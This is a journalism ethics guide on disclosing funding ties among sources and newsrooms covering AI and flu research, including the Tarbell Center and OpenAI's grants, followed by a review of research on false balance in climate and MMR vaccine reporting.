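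A funding tie matters least for a measurement that independent people have repeated. It matters more for a forecast, because the source chooses the assumptions. For a judgement about policy, readers need to know whose interests the source may share. Callan's client list doesn't weaken her point about the ferrets' bedding once another virologist has looked at the cages, but a story that quotes her call for a ban should include the list alongside it.

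Newsrooms can also discount experts too heavily for their funding ties. In *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, Leuz, Malani and colleagues (2023) found that medical papers with disclosed industry ties tended to receive more citations, partly because companies seek out good researchers. A desk that refused to quote anyone with a tie would lose many of the people who know most about unreleased AI models or flu vaccines.

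### What to print

A workable rule is to print a source's tie to any party that would gain or lose from what the source says in the story, if the tie is current or ended within the past three years. Many medical journals use a similar period, asking authors about the previous 36 months. Shares count for as long as the person holds them. The disclosure belongs beside the source's name, where readers decide whether to believe the quotation. Reporters should give the amount if they know it, but needn't hold the story to find out. If a source won't answer questions about ties, the story can say so.

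These sample lines use invented names, apart from Callan's.

- **Employment:** "Lena Ortiz, a safety researcher at the AI developer Northgate, which would have to pay for the tests the bill requires, said..."
- **Shares:** "Ortiz left Northgate in 2025 but still owns shares in it."
- **Consulting fees:** "Callan's consultancy advises two flu laboratories, which could lose work under a ban, and a maker of safety cabinets, which could gain from stricter rules."
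- **Research grant:** "The Hale Fund, which wants governments to study sunlight reflection, pays for Rao's research."
- **Think tank donors:** "AI companies provide a third of the institute's budget. It would not name its other donors."
- **Paid advocacy:** "An industry-funded campaign against state AI laws paid Price to make the video."

Some ties are too remote to disclose in a news story. Anyone with an index fund in their pension probably owns a little of Microsoft and Google, and readers learn nothing about a source from a disclosure that applies to nearly everyone. Under the broad definition that Barrios and colleagues used, 39 per cent of papers in a leading economics journal had a potential conflict. If every quotation came with a list of such ties, readers would soon skip all disclosures, including the important ones.

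Counting the steps between the source and the party with a stake in the story helps reporters decide whether to disclose a tie. A direct payment from that party to the source should almost always go in. If the party funds the source's employer, the tie belongs in the story when the money supports the work under discussion or makes up a large part of the employer's budget. A shared donor is a more distant tie, worth disclosing when the story is about the donor or a company the donor partly owns. Tallinn's link to Bengio would belong in a story about the UN panel's verdict on Anthropic, but not in one about Bengio's views on teaching mathematics.

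Dates can also rule out a funding tie as the explanation for an expert's view. Thomas Inglesby and Marc Lipsitch estimated the risk from flu experiments in 2014, some years before Open Philanthropy became a major funder of Inglesby's biosecurity centre, so the grants can't explain the estimate. They could still affect what he says about it today. The UN panel's other chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, co-founded the news site Rappler. The Omidyar Network invested in Rappler in 2015 and gave its stake to the site's managers in 2018. A profile of Ressa or an investigation of how the panel chose its funders might mention the investment. A daily story quoting her on AI could reasonably leave it out, provided the desk would do the same for a chair whose views it liked less.

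## Disclosing the newsroom's own ties to the parties

Dr Callan could fairly ask who pays the reporter, because news organisations have funding ties too. A donor may cover a reporter's salary. The newspaper may take grants from a company it writes about, license its archive to that company, or be suing it. Reporters and editors may also own shares in companies they cover or have partners who work for them. These ties may not affect the story, but readers can't take them into account unless they know about them.

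### How an outlet gets a stake in a story

A newsroom may quote experts who work for one of its donors. In 2022 the Associated Press (AP) announced that five philanthropies would give it more than $8 million over three years to cover climate change. One of them, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, has also supported AP's health and science reporting, and it employs several hundred biologists at American universities. If AP quotes one of these biologists on a flu experiment, the source works for an organization that also helps fund AP's science reporting.

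Licensing deals let an AI company use a publisher's articles to train its models or answer users' questions. OpenAI signed one with AP in 2023 and a five-year deal with News Corp in May 2024. Semafor's *AI companies freeze out partisan media* (2024) also listed the Financial Times and Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, among OpenAI's partners. A publisher that budgets for this income has a reason to want the AI company to prosper and renew the deal.

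Lawsuits create the opposite interest. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital have sued too. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". A plaintiff benefits when the defendant looks reckless, so the Times mentions the case in its stories about OpenAI. In 2025 the Times also agreed to license articles to Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. A story comparing OpenAI with Anthropic could therefore involve both kinds of tie.

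A list of donors does not show every stake a newsroom has in the companies it covers. In a memo to staff, TIME's editors (2026) praised a cover story that drew on "unprecedented access" inside OpenAI. They also announced a conference in Washington for AI leaders. A magazine that needs executives to grant it access and appear at its events has something to lose by offending them.

Personal relationships are the most awkward ties to raise with a colleague, but they take only seconds to disclose. On the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, Casey Newton told listeners that his partner worked at Anthropic, and his co-host Kevin Roose, then at The New York Times, told them about the newspaper's lawsuit.

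### The Tarbell Center and NBC News

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms covering AI. According to its *Fellowship* page, applicants take a work test and an interview with the centre before any newsroom interviews them. Successful applicants study AI and journalism full time for three months, then work at a newsroom from September to May. They earn $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, and some stay for another year. Editors at the host newsroom direct their work. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

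Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in donations to the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89 per cent and Jaan Tallinn 8 per cent, so most of the money traces back to early investors in Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave $150,000.

The centre also has a position on the risk itself. In a 2025 appeal for donations on Manifund, it listed the reasons newsrooms would fail to cover AI with enough urgency. One was that journalists doubted AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it. The centre said they doubted this mainly because they had not engaged with the evidence.

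In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said publicly that OpenAI had tried to intimidate its critics by serving him with two subpoenas. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding in the company's court battle with Elon Musk. NBC News then ran a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal tactics against several nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute.

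In December 2025, the news site Semafor published *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), which revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the network's story, not about the reporting. The company pointed out that the Future of Life Institute helps to fund Tarbell. NBC "quietly appended a disclosure" of the connection.

OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Its allies argue that newsrooms are accepting free labour from an ideological movement and letting it bias the coverage. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre never directs assignments or angles, and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings. An executive at one partner outlet agreed with him. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some critical of Anthropic, but thought editors should hesitate to host reporters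 paid by an outside group with a point of view. He said Semafor itself had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because the Future of Life Institute had a stake in the story and had given money to Tarbell, which was paying the story's author. The gift is only 0.6 per cent of Tarbell's recorded funding, although the share was larger in 2025, before later grants arrived. Crosson was right that the tie had no bearing on whether OpenAI had sent the subpoenas, which the company did not deny. But the tie could still have affected whose account of them the story treated as more credible. People who read the story when it was new would have missed the late disclosure, so NBC should at least have dated and explained the addition.

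An editor could also easily miss a tie between a source and a reporter's training programme. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell through Manifund after several of its journalists had interviewed him. He praised them for reading the research and asking critical questions. But if a fellow had then quoted him, the story would have relied on a source who had helped fund its author's programme.

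### The complaints of 2026

The criticism widened in 2026. In August, Briceno complained in a Fox News article that TIME and The Verge did not tell readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor paid for some of their AI reporters (Briceno, 2026, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*). In September, Bolt wrote on the website Townhall that TIME was hiding funding ties behind an alarmist cover (Bolt, 2026, *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover*). The Washington Examiner published a similar complaint the next day (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*).

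The arrangement they describe is real. The Verge has hosted several fellows, and Tarbell names Harry Booth of TIME among its placements. In a memo dated four weeks after the Fox article, TIME promoted Booth to staff writer and credited him as a co-author of its March 2026 cover story on Anthropic, but did not mention Tarbell. Booth joined the magazine in 2024, so a nine-month placement would have ended in 2025, and an extra year would have taken it into 2026. Those dates don't show who was paying him in March, though TIME could clarify that. Whoever was paying him, under the three-year rule for sources' ties, a story about Anthropic by a recent fellow should mention the fellowship. Townhall's accusation depends on who wrote the cover it objects to, because employing one former fellow does not give a magazine's other writers the same tie.

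The critics have positions of their own. Townhall describes itself as a leading conservative site, and the summary of its article links the cover to an "anti-AI panic" and a push for regulation. The Murdoch family controls both Fox News and News Corp, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI. None of that makes the critics' claims false, but Tarbell's money is not the only relevant financial tie at the outlets they criticise. TIME and Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, signed licensing deals with OpenAI in 2024. Marc Benioff, who bought TIME in 2018, runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic.

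In November the financial site ZeroHedge, a frequent critic of the mainstream press, made a stronger case against The New York Times. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised it in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026). The Times had just hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI for its opinion section. On the day Anthropic set the price for its stock market debut, the paper published her essay on what the company's employees believe. Earlier in the year she had received $50,000 from a residency programme run by the Omidyar Network, whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. According to ZeroHedge, the essay did not disclose this connection.

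The Omidyar Network said its residents have full editorial control, and 凤凰网 noted that there was no direct evidence of interference. ZeroHedge's report included no response from the Times. On these facts, the tie should have been disclosed alongside the essay, because the payment was recent and the funder owned part of the company she was writing about. ZeroHedge also mentioned Sun's support from Tarbell, but that point is weaker. Crosson said the centre had paid for a different article, about data centres, and that the article had disclosed the funding.

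### Money from OpenAI

Three of OpenAI's commitments to American journalism total $23 million in cash and software credits, close to the roughly $26 million that donors have given Tarbell.

| OpenAI's commitment | Cash | Credits for its software |
|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lenfest Institute, 2024 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| American Journalism Project, renewal | $5 million | $3 million |
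| **Total** | **$12.5 million** | **$10.5 million** |

The American Journalism Project, which supports local nonprofit newsrooms, passed money from OpenAI's first grant to 31 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The Lenfest programme, which OpenAI and Microsoft fund equally, pays for AI specialists at big-city newspapers (Nieman Lab, *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program*, 2024). OpenAI has also given more than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions to two journalism schools and helped to launch a journalism ethics programme at New York University (OpenAI, 2026).

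Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the company regards its local news partnerships as part of its mission and not as a commercial necessity. OpenAI is defending copyright suits from newspapers, and CJR noted that its first grant to the American Journalism Project came less than a week after the AP licensing deal. The timing doesn't prove that the grant served OpenAI's commercial interests, but it is a reason for newsrooms to disclose grants as carefully as they disclose licences.

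Most of OpenAI's money pays for software and engineers, while Tarbell's pays for people who write about AI, so a dollar from Tarbell is more likely to affect a particular story about risk. The danger with OpenAI's money is that a newsroom that has built its tools on free credits will find it expensive to fall out with the company. A local newsroom that gets OpenAI's money through the American Journalism Project is also two steps removed from the company, as NBC's reporter was from the Future of Life Institute. If it covers an OpenAI data centre, it should disclose the grant.

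Other funders of AI reporting take the opposite view from Tarbell. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announced nine fellows, who can each receive up to $25,000. It accused technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing "extinction narratives". An editor who would label a story by a Tarbell fellow should also label one by a Pulitzer Center fellow.

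Axios uses a standing disclosure, which it also printed under its report on the grant renewal. It begins with "Axios and OpenAI have a licensing and technology agreement" and ends with "Axios has editorial independence." In between, it lists the terms: the deal gives OpenAI access to part of the Axios archive, helps pay for new local editions and supplies some AI tools. This disclosure is better than most because it includes what each side gets, but it omits the amount, and readers have to take the claim of independence on trust.

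### Five safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall between funders and editors | A donor ordering, changing or killing a story | The donor's choice of subjects and people; the newsroom's hope of renewal |
| Disclosure on each article | Readers mistaking a funded story for an unfunded one | Any influence on the story; forgetting the line |
| Standing funders page | Secret donors | Readers who never open it |
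| Recusal | The person with the tie working on the story | Colleagues' loyalties; ties of the whole organisation |
| Refusing or returning money | The tie itself | Work that now has no funding; influence from earlier gifts |

Nonprofit newsrooms often adopt the firewall wording of their trade body, the Institute for Nonprofit News. The version used by AJI, which publishes the political news site NOTUS, gives donors "no right of review or influence of editorial content". *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two firewalls at Tarbell, one between the centre and its donors and another between the centre and the newsrooms. But Tarbell interviews the candidates before the newsrooms do and trains them for three months, so its outlook could affect coverage even if no one contacts an editor.

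A firewall also can't stop a donor from deciding which jobs exist. NBC took on its fellow a month before it announced major layoffs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell pledged in October 2026 to spend that amount on AI journalism by the end of 2027. The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, Roose and Newton's new video podcast for the American public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR desk covering politics, money and power. Even if NPR's editors have complete freedom over every episode, they may still cover AI more than they would have without the money.

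Tarbell asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but the NBC story shows that a newsroom can easily miss the most relevant tie. Tarbell publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000, and in late 2025 the Washington Examiner found the Future of Life Institute among them. An editor at NBC could have checked the list before publication. Even when a newsroom prints a disclosure, many readers overlook it, and a funders page like the one on the investigative site Proof News mainly helps other journalists.

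Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* has the clearest recusal rules. Tarbell publishes Transformer, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may cover its competitors if the article discloses the relationship. Covering a competitor is still a conflict if the couple's savings are in the spouse's company. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover. The policy exempts friendships, which is practical in a small field but leaves out some strong loyalties. The New York Times can't recuse itself from covering OpenAI, because the whole organisation is suing the company.

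Refusing money is the only safeguard that removes the tie. In September 2026 Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was about 0.1 per cent of Tarbell's recorded funding, and a newsroom would find it much harder to return a grant that paid for a fifth of its staff.

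### Does the money change the coverage?

Richard Tofel, a former president of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, told Nieman fellows at Harvard that donors pose no greater danger than advertisers always have, and that newsrooms can adapt the old rules to them. His remarks appear in *Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism* (Cattel, 2026). If he is right, research on advertising is relevant, and it is not wholly reassuring. In 2006 the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz found that three American personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that advertised with them. They found no such link at The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. Graham Beattie and colleagues reported in 2021 that American newspapers, which presumably had firewalls between advertising and news, gave less coverage to car safety recalls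 when the manufacturer had advertised with them more regularly.

For a 2019 study, Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed 74 people involved in donor-funded international news. They found that foundation money steered journalists towards longer stories on themes the foundations cared about, even though the foundations had not tried to dictate content.

There is little evidence about whether funders influence AI coverage. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 Tarbell fellows and found safety and regulation among the most frequent topics, but it didn't compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also write about those topics. Fellows have also written favourable stories about AI, and Transformer has criticised AI safety campaigners for hiding their donors. These examples count against crude control by funders, but they can't rule out a gradual shift in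 which subjects get covered. A better test would compare fellows with colleagues on the same desk, counting topics, sources and headlines before and after the funding began. Researchers could do the same at newsrooms with OpenAI grants, where the funding might lead reporters not to write certain stories.

### A test before publication

Before a risk story runs, the editor can imagine that the party it treats worst has a complete list of everyone who pays the newsroom or the people who worked on the story. If that party could use a tie on the list to embarrass the newsroom, the article should disclose that tie.

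The reporter can't identify all of the newsroom's ties alone, because the business side knows about licences, grants and lawsuits. If an outside body pays anyone working on the story, someone should check its donor list against the names in the article. The editor should then ask whether the newsroom would want readers to know about a similar tie to the other side. If a fellow funded by OpenAI had written a story defending the subpoenas, NBC would surely have wanted readers to know. When a tie is so close that readers would doubt the reporting even with a disclosure, another reporter should take the story.

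Very remote ties can stay out. Nobody needs to know that a reporter had a free ChatGPT subscription at journalism school.

Two sentences near the top of the NBC story would have been enough: "The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays this reporter's salary. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in this story." A local newsroom with grant money from an AI company could write, "OpenAI, which plans to use the data centre, helps fund this newsroom through the American Journalism Project."

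## False balance and how to avoid it

After checking sources and their funding, a reporter has to decide how much room to give each one. Reporters usually find somebody on each side and quote them at similar length. If the evidence clearly favours one side, this creates false balance, where two positions are presented as equally supported when they are not. Time describes stories that set an expert against a celebrity or someone speaking outside their field, and stories that pair two real experts but make them look more evenly matched than the evidence allows. An editor can easily miss the second kind because both experts would pass a credentials check.

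### Why reporters balance

Most reporters learn to balance opposing views by covering politics, where it works well. Two candidates deserve a similar hearing because voters will choose between them, and a person accused of something deserves a chance to answer. The habit causes trouble on factual questions, such as whether a vaccine causes autism, because the answer depends on evidence rather than votes.

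Balance also protects the newsroom from complaints, because an editor can point to the paragraph that gave the other side. Some critics cited by Time call this cowardice, saying the reporter fears looking biased more than being biased.

The third reason is lack of time. A reporter who can't assess a study before deadline can still find someone who disagrees with it. In the Center for Health Journalism's *How one reporter cuts through the noise on autism*, a reporter describes covering the US government's September 2025 announcement linking autism to Tylenol (paracetamol). She had spent the previous six weeks reading about autism and getting to know researchers for a different story, so she already knew the basics and published within two days. Few reporters get that much time to prepare. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, criticises coverage of the announcement for treating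 the president's warnings and the scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

When reporters strictly balance both sides of a story, an interested party such as a company can get half the coverage by supplying one credentialed dissenter. For decades the tobacco industry supplied scientists who said that the dangers of smoking were unproven, and reporters felt they had to give them equal space.

### Four American newspapers and the climate

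Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published the best-known count of false balance in 2004. They sampled news articles on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35 per cent included both views but emphasised the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between those that stressed doubts about the human role and those that mentioned only the human role.

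Their verdict is fairer to the later articles than to the earlier ones. The UN's climate panel did not report a "discernible human influence" on the climate until 1995, so a reporter who quoted a doubter in 1989 reflected the science of the time more accurately than one who did so in 2002.

Later counts found much less false balance in climate coverage. Maxwell Boykoff reported in 2007 that American newspapers had stopped diverging significantly from the scientific consensus by 2005. A 2021 study by Lucy McAllister, Boykoff and colleagues examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five countries. About 90 per cent accurately represented the human contribution to climate change, though several conservative newspapers were less accurate than the rest.

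In 2019 Alexander Petersen and colleagues compared the media visibility of 386 prominent climate contrarians with that of 386 heavily cited climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49 per cent more articles overall. In mainstream outlets alone, the two groups appeared about equally often, although contrarians are a tiny minority among researchers. These counts include articles that name contrarians to rebut them, so they don't contradict the finding that most newspaper articles get the science right.

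### The MMR vaccine

In February 1998, *The Lancet* published a paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel complaints and developmental disorders. At a press conference, he suggested that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might be involved, and that parents should have their children vaccinated against each disease separately. Large studies in several countries later found no link between MMR and autism.

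British coverage of the MMR vaccine peaked in early 2002, after the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received it. Fewer than a third of that year's reports in the broadsheets, the more serious national papers, mentioned the overwhelming evidence that the vaccine was safe. When Ian Hargreaves and colleagues at Cardiff University surveyed the public during the controversy, 53 per cent of people thought the two sides had equal evidence, and only 23 per cent knew that most of the evidence favoured the vaccine. Uptake among young children in England fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04.

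The survey shows that many people took equal coverage as a sign of equal evidence. It can't show how much of that fall was due to balanced reporting, and some papers campaigned openly for the parents, which is a different fault.

Tammy Boyce, who wrote a 2007 book about the coverage, found that balance had created the impression of a scientific controversy where none existed. One lesson was to describe the evidence as well as the people. A study of twelve children with no comparison group can't show that a vaccine causes anything, particularly when the first signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children get the vaccine. Another lesson was to keep specialists on the story. Many reports at the peak came from general and political reporters, who knew less than their health colleagues about which studies mattered. Asking about money would also have helped, because lawyers preparing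 a case against the manufacturers had paid Wakefield. The journalist Brian Deer revealed this in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

### What two opposing quotations do

When a newsroom quotes both sides of an issue, adding a count of how many experts agree with each may not prevent false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this with film reviews. American participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Some also read one extract labelled as coming from the best review and one labelled as coming from the worst. Although they had seen the full count, these participants distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided critics.

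Researchers often express the size of such an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Koehler ran the film experiment three times, with 195, 300 and 301 people before exclusions, and got effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each extract, which made them read it properly.

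He then ran a study on economics, with 393 people in the final sample. Each saw one statement and the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed with it. On one statement, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, 93 per cent agreed and 2 per cent disagreed. Adding one comment from each side made participants perceive less agreement on statements like this, but made little difference on questions that divided the panel. It also made them less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy.

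Koehler offers several possible explanations. Readers may not discount a comment enough, even when they know someone chose it for being unusual. Seeing two speakers may lead readers to think opinion is evenly split, or the conflict may make them feel that nobody knows. His experiments did not distinguish between these explanations or cover scientific topics.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) divided 714 Americans into five groups and asked them what percentage of climate scientists agreed that people were causing global warming. Four of the groups first read a mock news article that gave contrarian scientists the same standing as mainstream ones.

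| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| No article | 68.9% |
| The balanced article | 63.5% |
| A warning about false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| Evidence of 97 per cent agreement, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the evidence and the warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The article alone lowered the estimate by 5.4 points, a *d* of about 0.24. It had no statistically significant effect on whether people accepted that humans were warming the planet or on which policies they supported. The participants who gave the high figures at the bottom of the table had just read the number 97, so the question was partly a test of memory.

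Telling audiences that a dissenter is not an expert may not correct false balance. Megan Imundo and David Rapp ran three experiments in which people encountered contrarian statements about climate change, either alone or beside a climate scientist's argument. According to SARMAC's *JARMAC Editor's Choice* (2022), a summary from the society that publishes the journal, the statements reduced perceived consensus whatever the contrarian's expertise. Adding a sentence about the broader agreement among experts helped offset the effect. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp compares the situation to 99 doctors who say you need an operation and one who says you don't. Most patients would listen to the 99, but a broadcast with one guest from each side doesn't show how many experts agree.

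Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes a contrarian statement that "climate change is not a problem". That is a judgement about how bad the consequences will be. The 97 per cent consensus figure is about whether people are causing the warming, so it doesn't answer the statement directly. A reporter who adds a line about consensus should check that the experts agreed on the claim the dissenter disputes.

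### Three remedies

The media researcher Sharon Dunwoody proposed weight-of-evidence reporting in 2005. Reporters would find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay and tell the audience, while still quoting the dissenters. They would not have to work out who was right. In 2016 Patrice Kohl, Dunwoody and colleagues found that telling readers how expert opinion was divided among the competing claims reduced some of the uncertainty they felt after reading about a lopsided dispute. Pictures may strengthen the message. Graham Dixon and colleagues found that a statement of the evidence on vaccines and autism worked better beside a photograph of one or more scientists who represented the majority view.

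These tests made the dispute fairly prominent. In real news, the line about consensus often comes near the end of a story about something else. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues imitated this in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information* (2021), with an article about climate change raising the price of beer. One group's version added, in the second-last paragraph, that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing the warming. In a sample of 1,048 Americans, this group estimated the agreement at 84.6 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent among those who read nothing first or read the article without the addition. The effect was small (*d* = 0.23) and close to that of stating the 97 per cent figure alone.

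The consensus line did not otherwise make readers more likely to believe in climate change, expect it to affect them or want more action, and it did not backfire among conservatives. Rode and colleagues made everyone stay on the page for at least a minute, so the line might have even less effect in ordinary reading. The experiment shows that readers can absorb a consensus line from a news story, but it doesn't show that the line would cancel out an opposing quotation, because the article included no contrarian.

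Broadcasters can also invite more guests from the side with the evidence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this on 887 people, nearly all of them students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease, dysomeria, and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched a mock television discussion in which a denier attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty. The panel had either three people on each side or five supporters of the vaccine and one denier. In some versions a supporter answered the denier, and in others the supporters stayed silent. In the second and third experiments, some participants also read a short explanation of false balance beforehand.

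Viewers' opinions moved by different amounts, and the table shows roughly what share of that variation each measure explained beyond what the others did. Each cell gives the figure from the second experiment, then the figure from the third.

| Measure | Attitude to the vaccine | Intention to get it | Confidence in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter answers the denier | 5.9% / 11.6% | 7.8% / 12.9% | 10.8% / 15.4% |
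| Viewers read a warning first | 1.9% / 0.3% | 3.7% / 1.8% | 2.7% / 2.2% |
| Supporters outnumber deniers five to one | 0.1% / 0.5% | under 0.1% / 0.6% | 0.4% / 0.2% |

Outnumbering the denier had no detectable effect in either experiment, although about four in five viewers could recall exactly how many people were on each side. The warning had a small effect on everything except attitudes in the third experiment. The first experiment, with only 101 people, gave hints that outnumbering worked if a supporter also replied, but the larger experiments did not confirm this.

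Schmid and colleagues recommend the warning, which is cheap and can run before any programme, but their figures give stronger support to letting the scientist reply. A producer who books five scientists and leaves them two minutes to answer has probably misdirected the effort. However, the extra supporters in the experiments added no new arguments. When all five spoke in the third experiment, they divided up the points one person had made before. A panel whose members each contributed different evidence might do better.

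### Why the results disagree

Koehler found that opposing comments distorted people's views even beside an exact count, while Imundo and Rapp found that a statement of consensus helped. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared a count alone with a count plus two comments. No group read the comments without the count, so his results can't show how much the count helped. In the study by Cook and colleagues, everyone who read about the 97 per cent also read the balanced article, so their study can't show how much higher those participants' estimates would have been without it. Most likely, a consensus statement corrects part of the distortion, while leaving out an unsupported opposing quotation avoids it.

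The experiments also measured different outcomes. Koehler asked participants how much the experts agreed, while Schmid and colleagues asked whether participants wanted the vaccine. Rode and colleagues asked about both kinds of belief, but changed only people's estimates of what scientists think. Viewers of the five-to-one panel may well have noticed that most experts supported the vaccine and still found the denier's story frightening.

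Older research is mixed as well. Julia Corbett and Jessica Durfee found in 2004 that readers were most certain about global warming when an article presented a new finding alongside the results of other studies, and that adding a scientist who disagreed had no reliable effect. An editor can reasonably expect an opposing quotation on a settled question to do some harm, though usually not much in a single story. Most of these experiments used one short exposure, whereas the British public read about MMR for years.

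### Gerken's two principles and the BBC's rule

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken argues that false balance comes from a conflict between two principles that seem sensible. Balanced reporting means presenting opposing hypotheses without favouring either. Reliable reporting means presenting the hypotheses with the most reliable support and leaving out those without it. A reporter can't follow both principles when one side has much better evidence.

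Many critics of false balance would drop the first principle, but Gerken thinks this goes too far. Science depends on people attacking accepted ideas, and a new hypothesis has little support because nobody has tested it yet. People outside the mainstream sometimes notice a problem before they can prove it. Banning every poorly supported claim would also stop reporters from debunking myths, since they have to mention a myth to explain what is wrong with it.

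So Gerken revises both principles. Reporters may include a weakly supported hypothesis, though they don't have to. If they do, they should tell readers how strong the scientific support for each side is and what kind it is, which goes further than counting experts. For MMR, a reporter would write that the claim that the vaccine causes autism began with a study of 12 children and no comparison group, and that later studies covered hundreds of thousands of children in several countries. Readers can then see why the experts agree. Gerken admits that reporters often lack the space or the knowledge to do this. The support for his version is also indirect, since it comes from experiments in which people responded well to explanations and data.

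Ofcom's *Broadcast Code Section 5*, the regulator's news rules for British broadcasters, addresses the same conflict. It requires "due impartiality", where "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject. Under the code, broadcasters do not have to give every view equal time. On major matters of public policy, they must also include a wide range of significant views and give each "due weight". The BBC has long had its own due weight rule, which lets it give a minority view less room than the prevailing consensus.

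The BBC has not always avoided false balance. A 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then its governing body, led to workshops on the problem. In 2014 the Trust asked staff to try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make that clear. In 2017 the *Today* radio programme let the former chancellor Nigel Lawson say, without challenge, that global temperatures had not risen over the previous decade. Ofcom found that the broadcast had broken its rules. In 2018 the BBC's head of news told staff that they didn't need a climate change denier for balance, just as they didn't need someone to deny a football score.

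The BBC's current guidelines took effect on 1 September 2025. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that they put impartiality first, before accuracy. Tim Davie, the director general at the time, called impartiality the BBC's "very essence", according to Documentary magazine. The order of the chapters doesn't change what "due" impartiality means. But an editor who took the ranking literally might worry more about seeming partial than about being wrong, and worrying about seeming partial is one cause of false balance.

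Due weight and Gerken's principle overlap, but an editor could satisfy the BBC's rule just by giving the dissenter 20 seconds and the scientist two minutes. The German experiments suggest that viewers learn little from such differences in airtime. Gerken would also want the presenter to explain why one side got less time. *A dangerous balancing act*, a 2019 essay on science coverage, quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who combined the two ideas by calling for "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence".

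### Aircraft trails, and who knows the answer

All these remedies depend on someone knowing where the weight of evidence lies. The researchers supplied that answer in their experiments. Koehler had the economists' votes, Cook and Rode used the 97 per cent figure, and Schmid's team invented the disease. None of them tested whether a reporter could find the answer by deadline. If a reporter gets it wrong, a confident line about the weight of evidence will mislead readers more than two opposing quotations would. In 2020, a reporter who treated the *Lancet* statement on the origin of Covid-19 as representative of expert opinion would have made that mistake.

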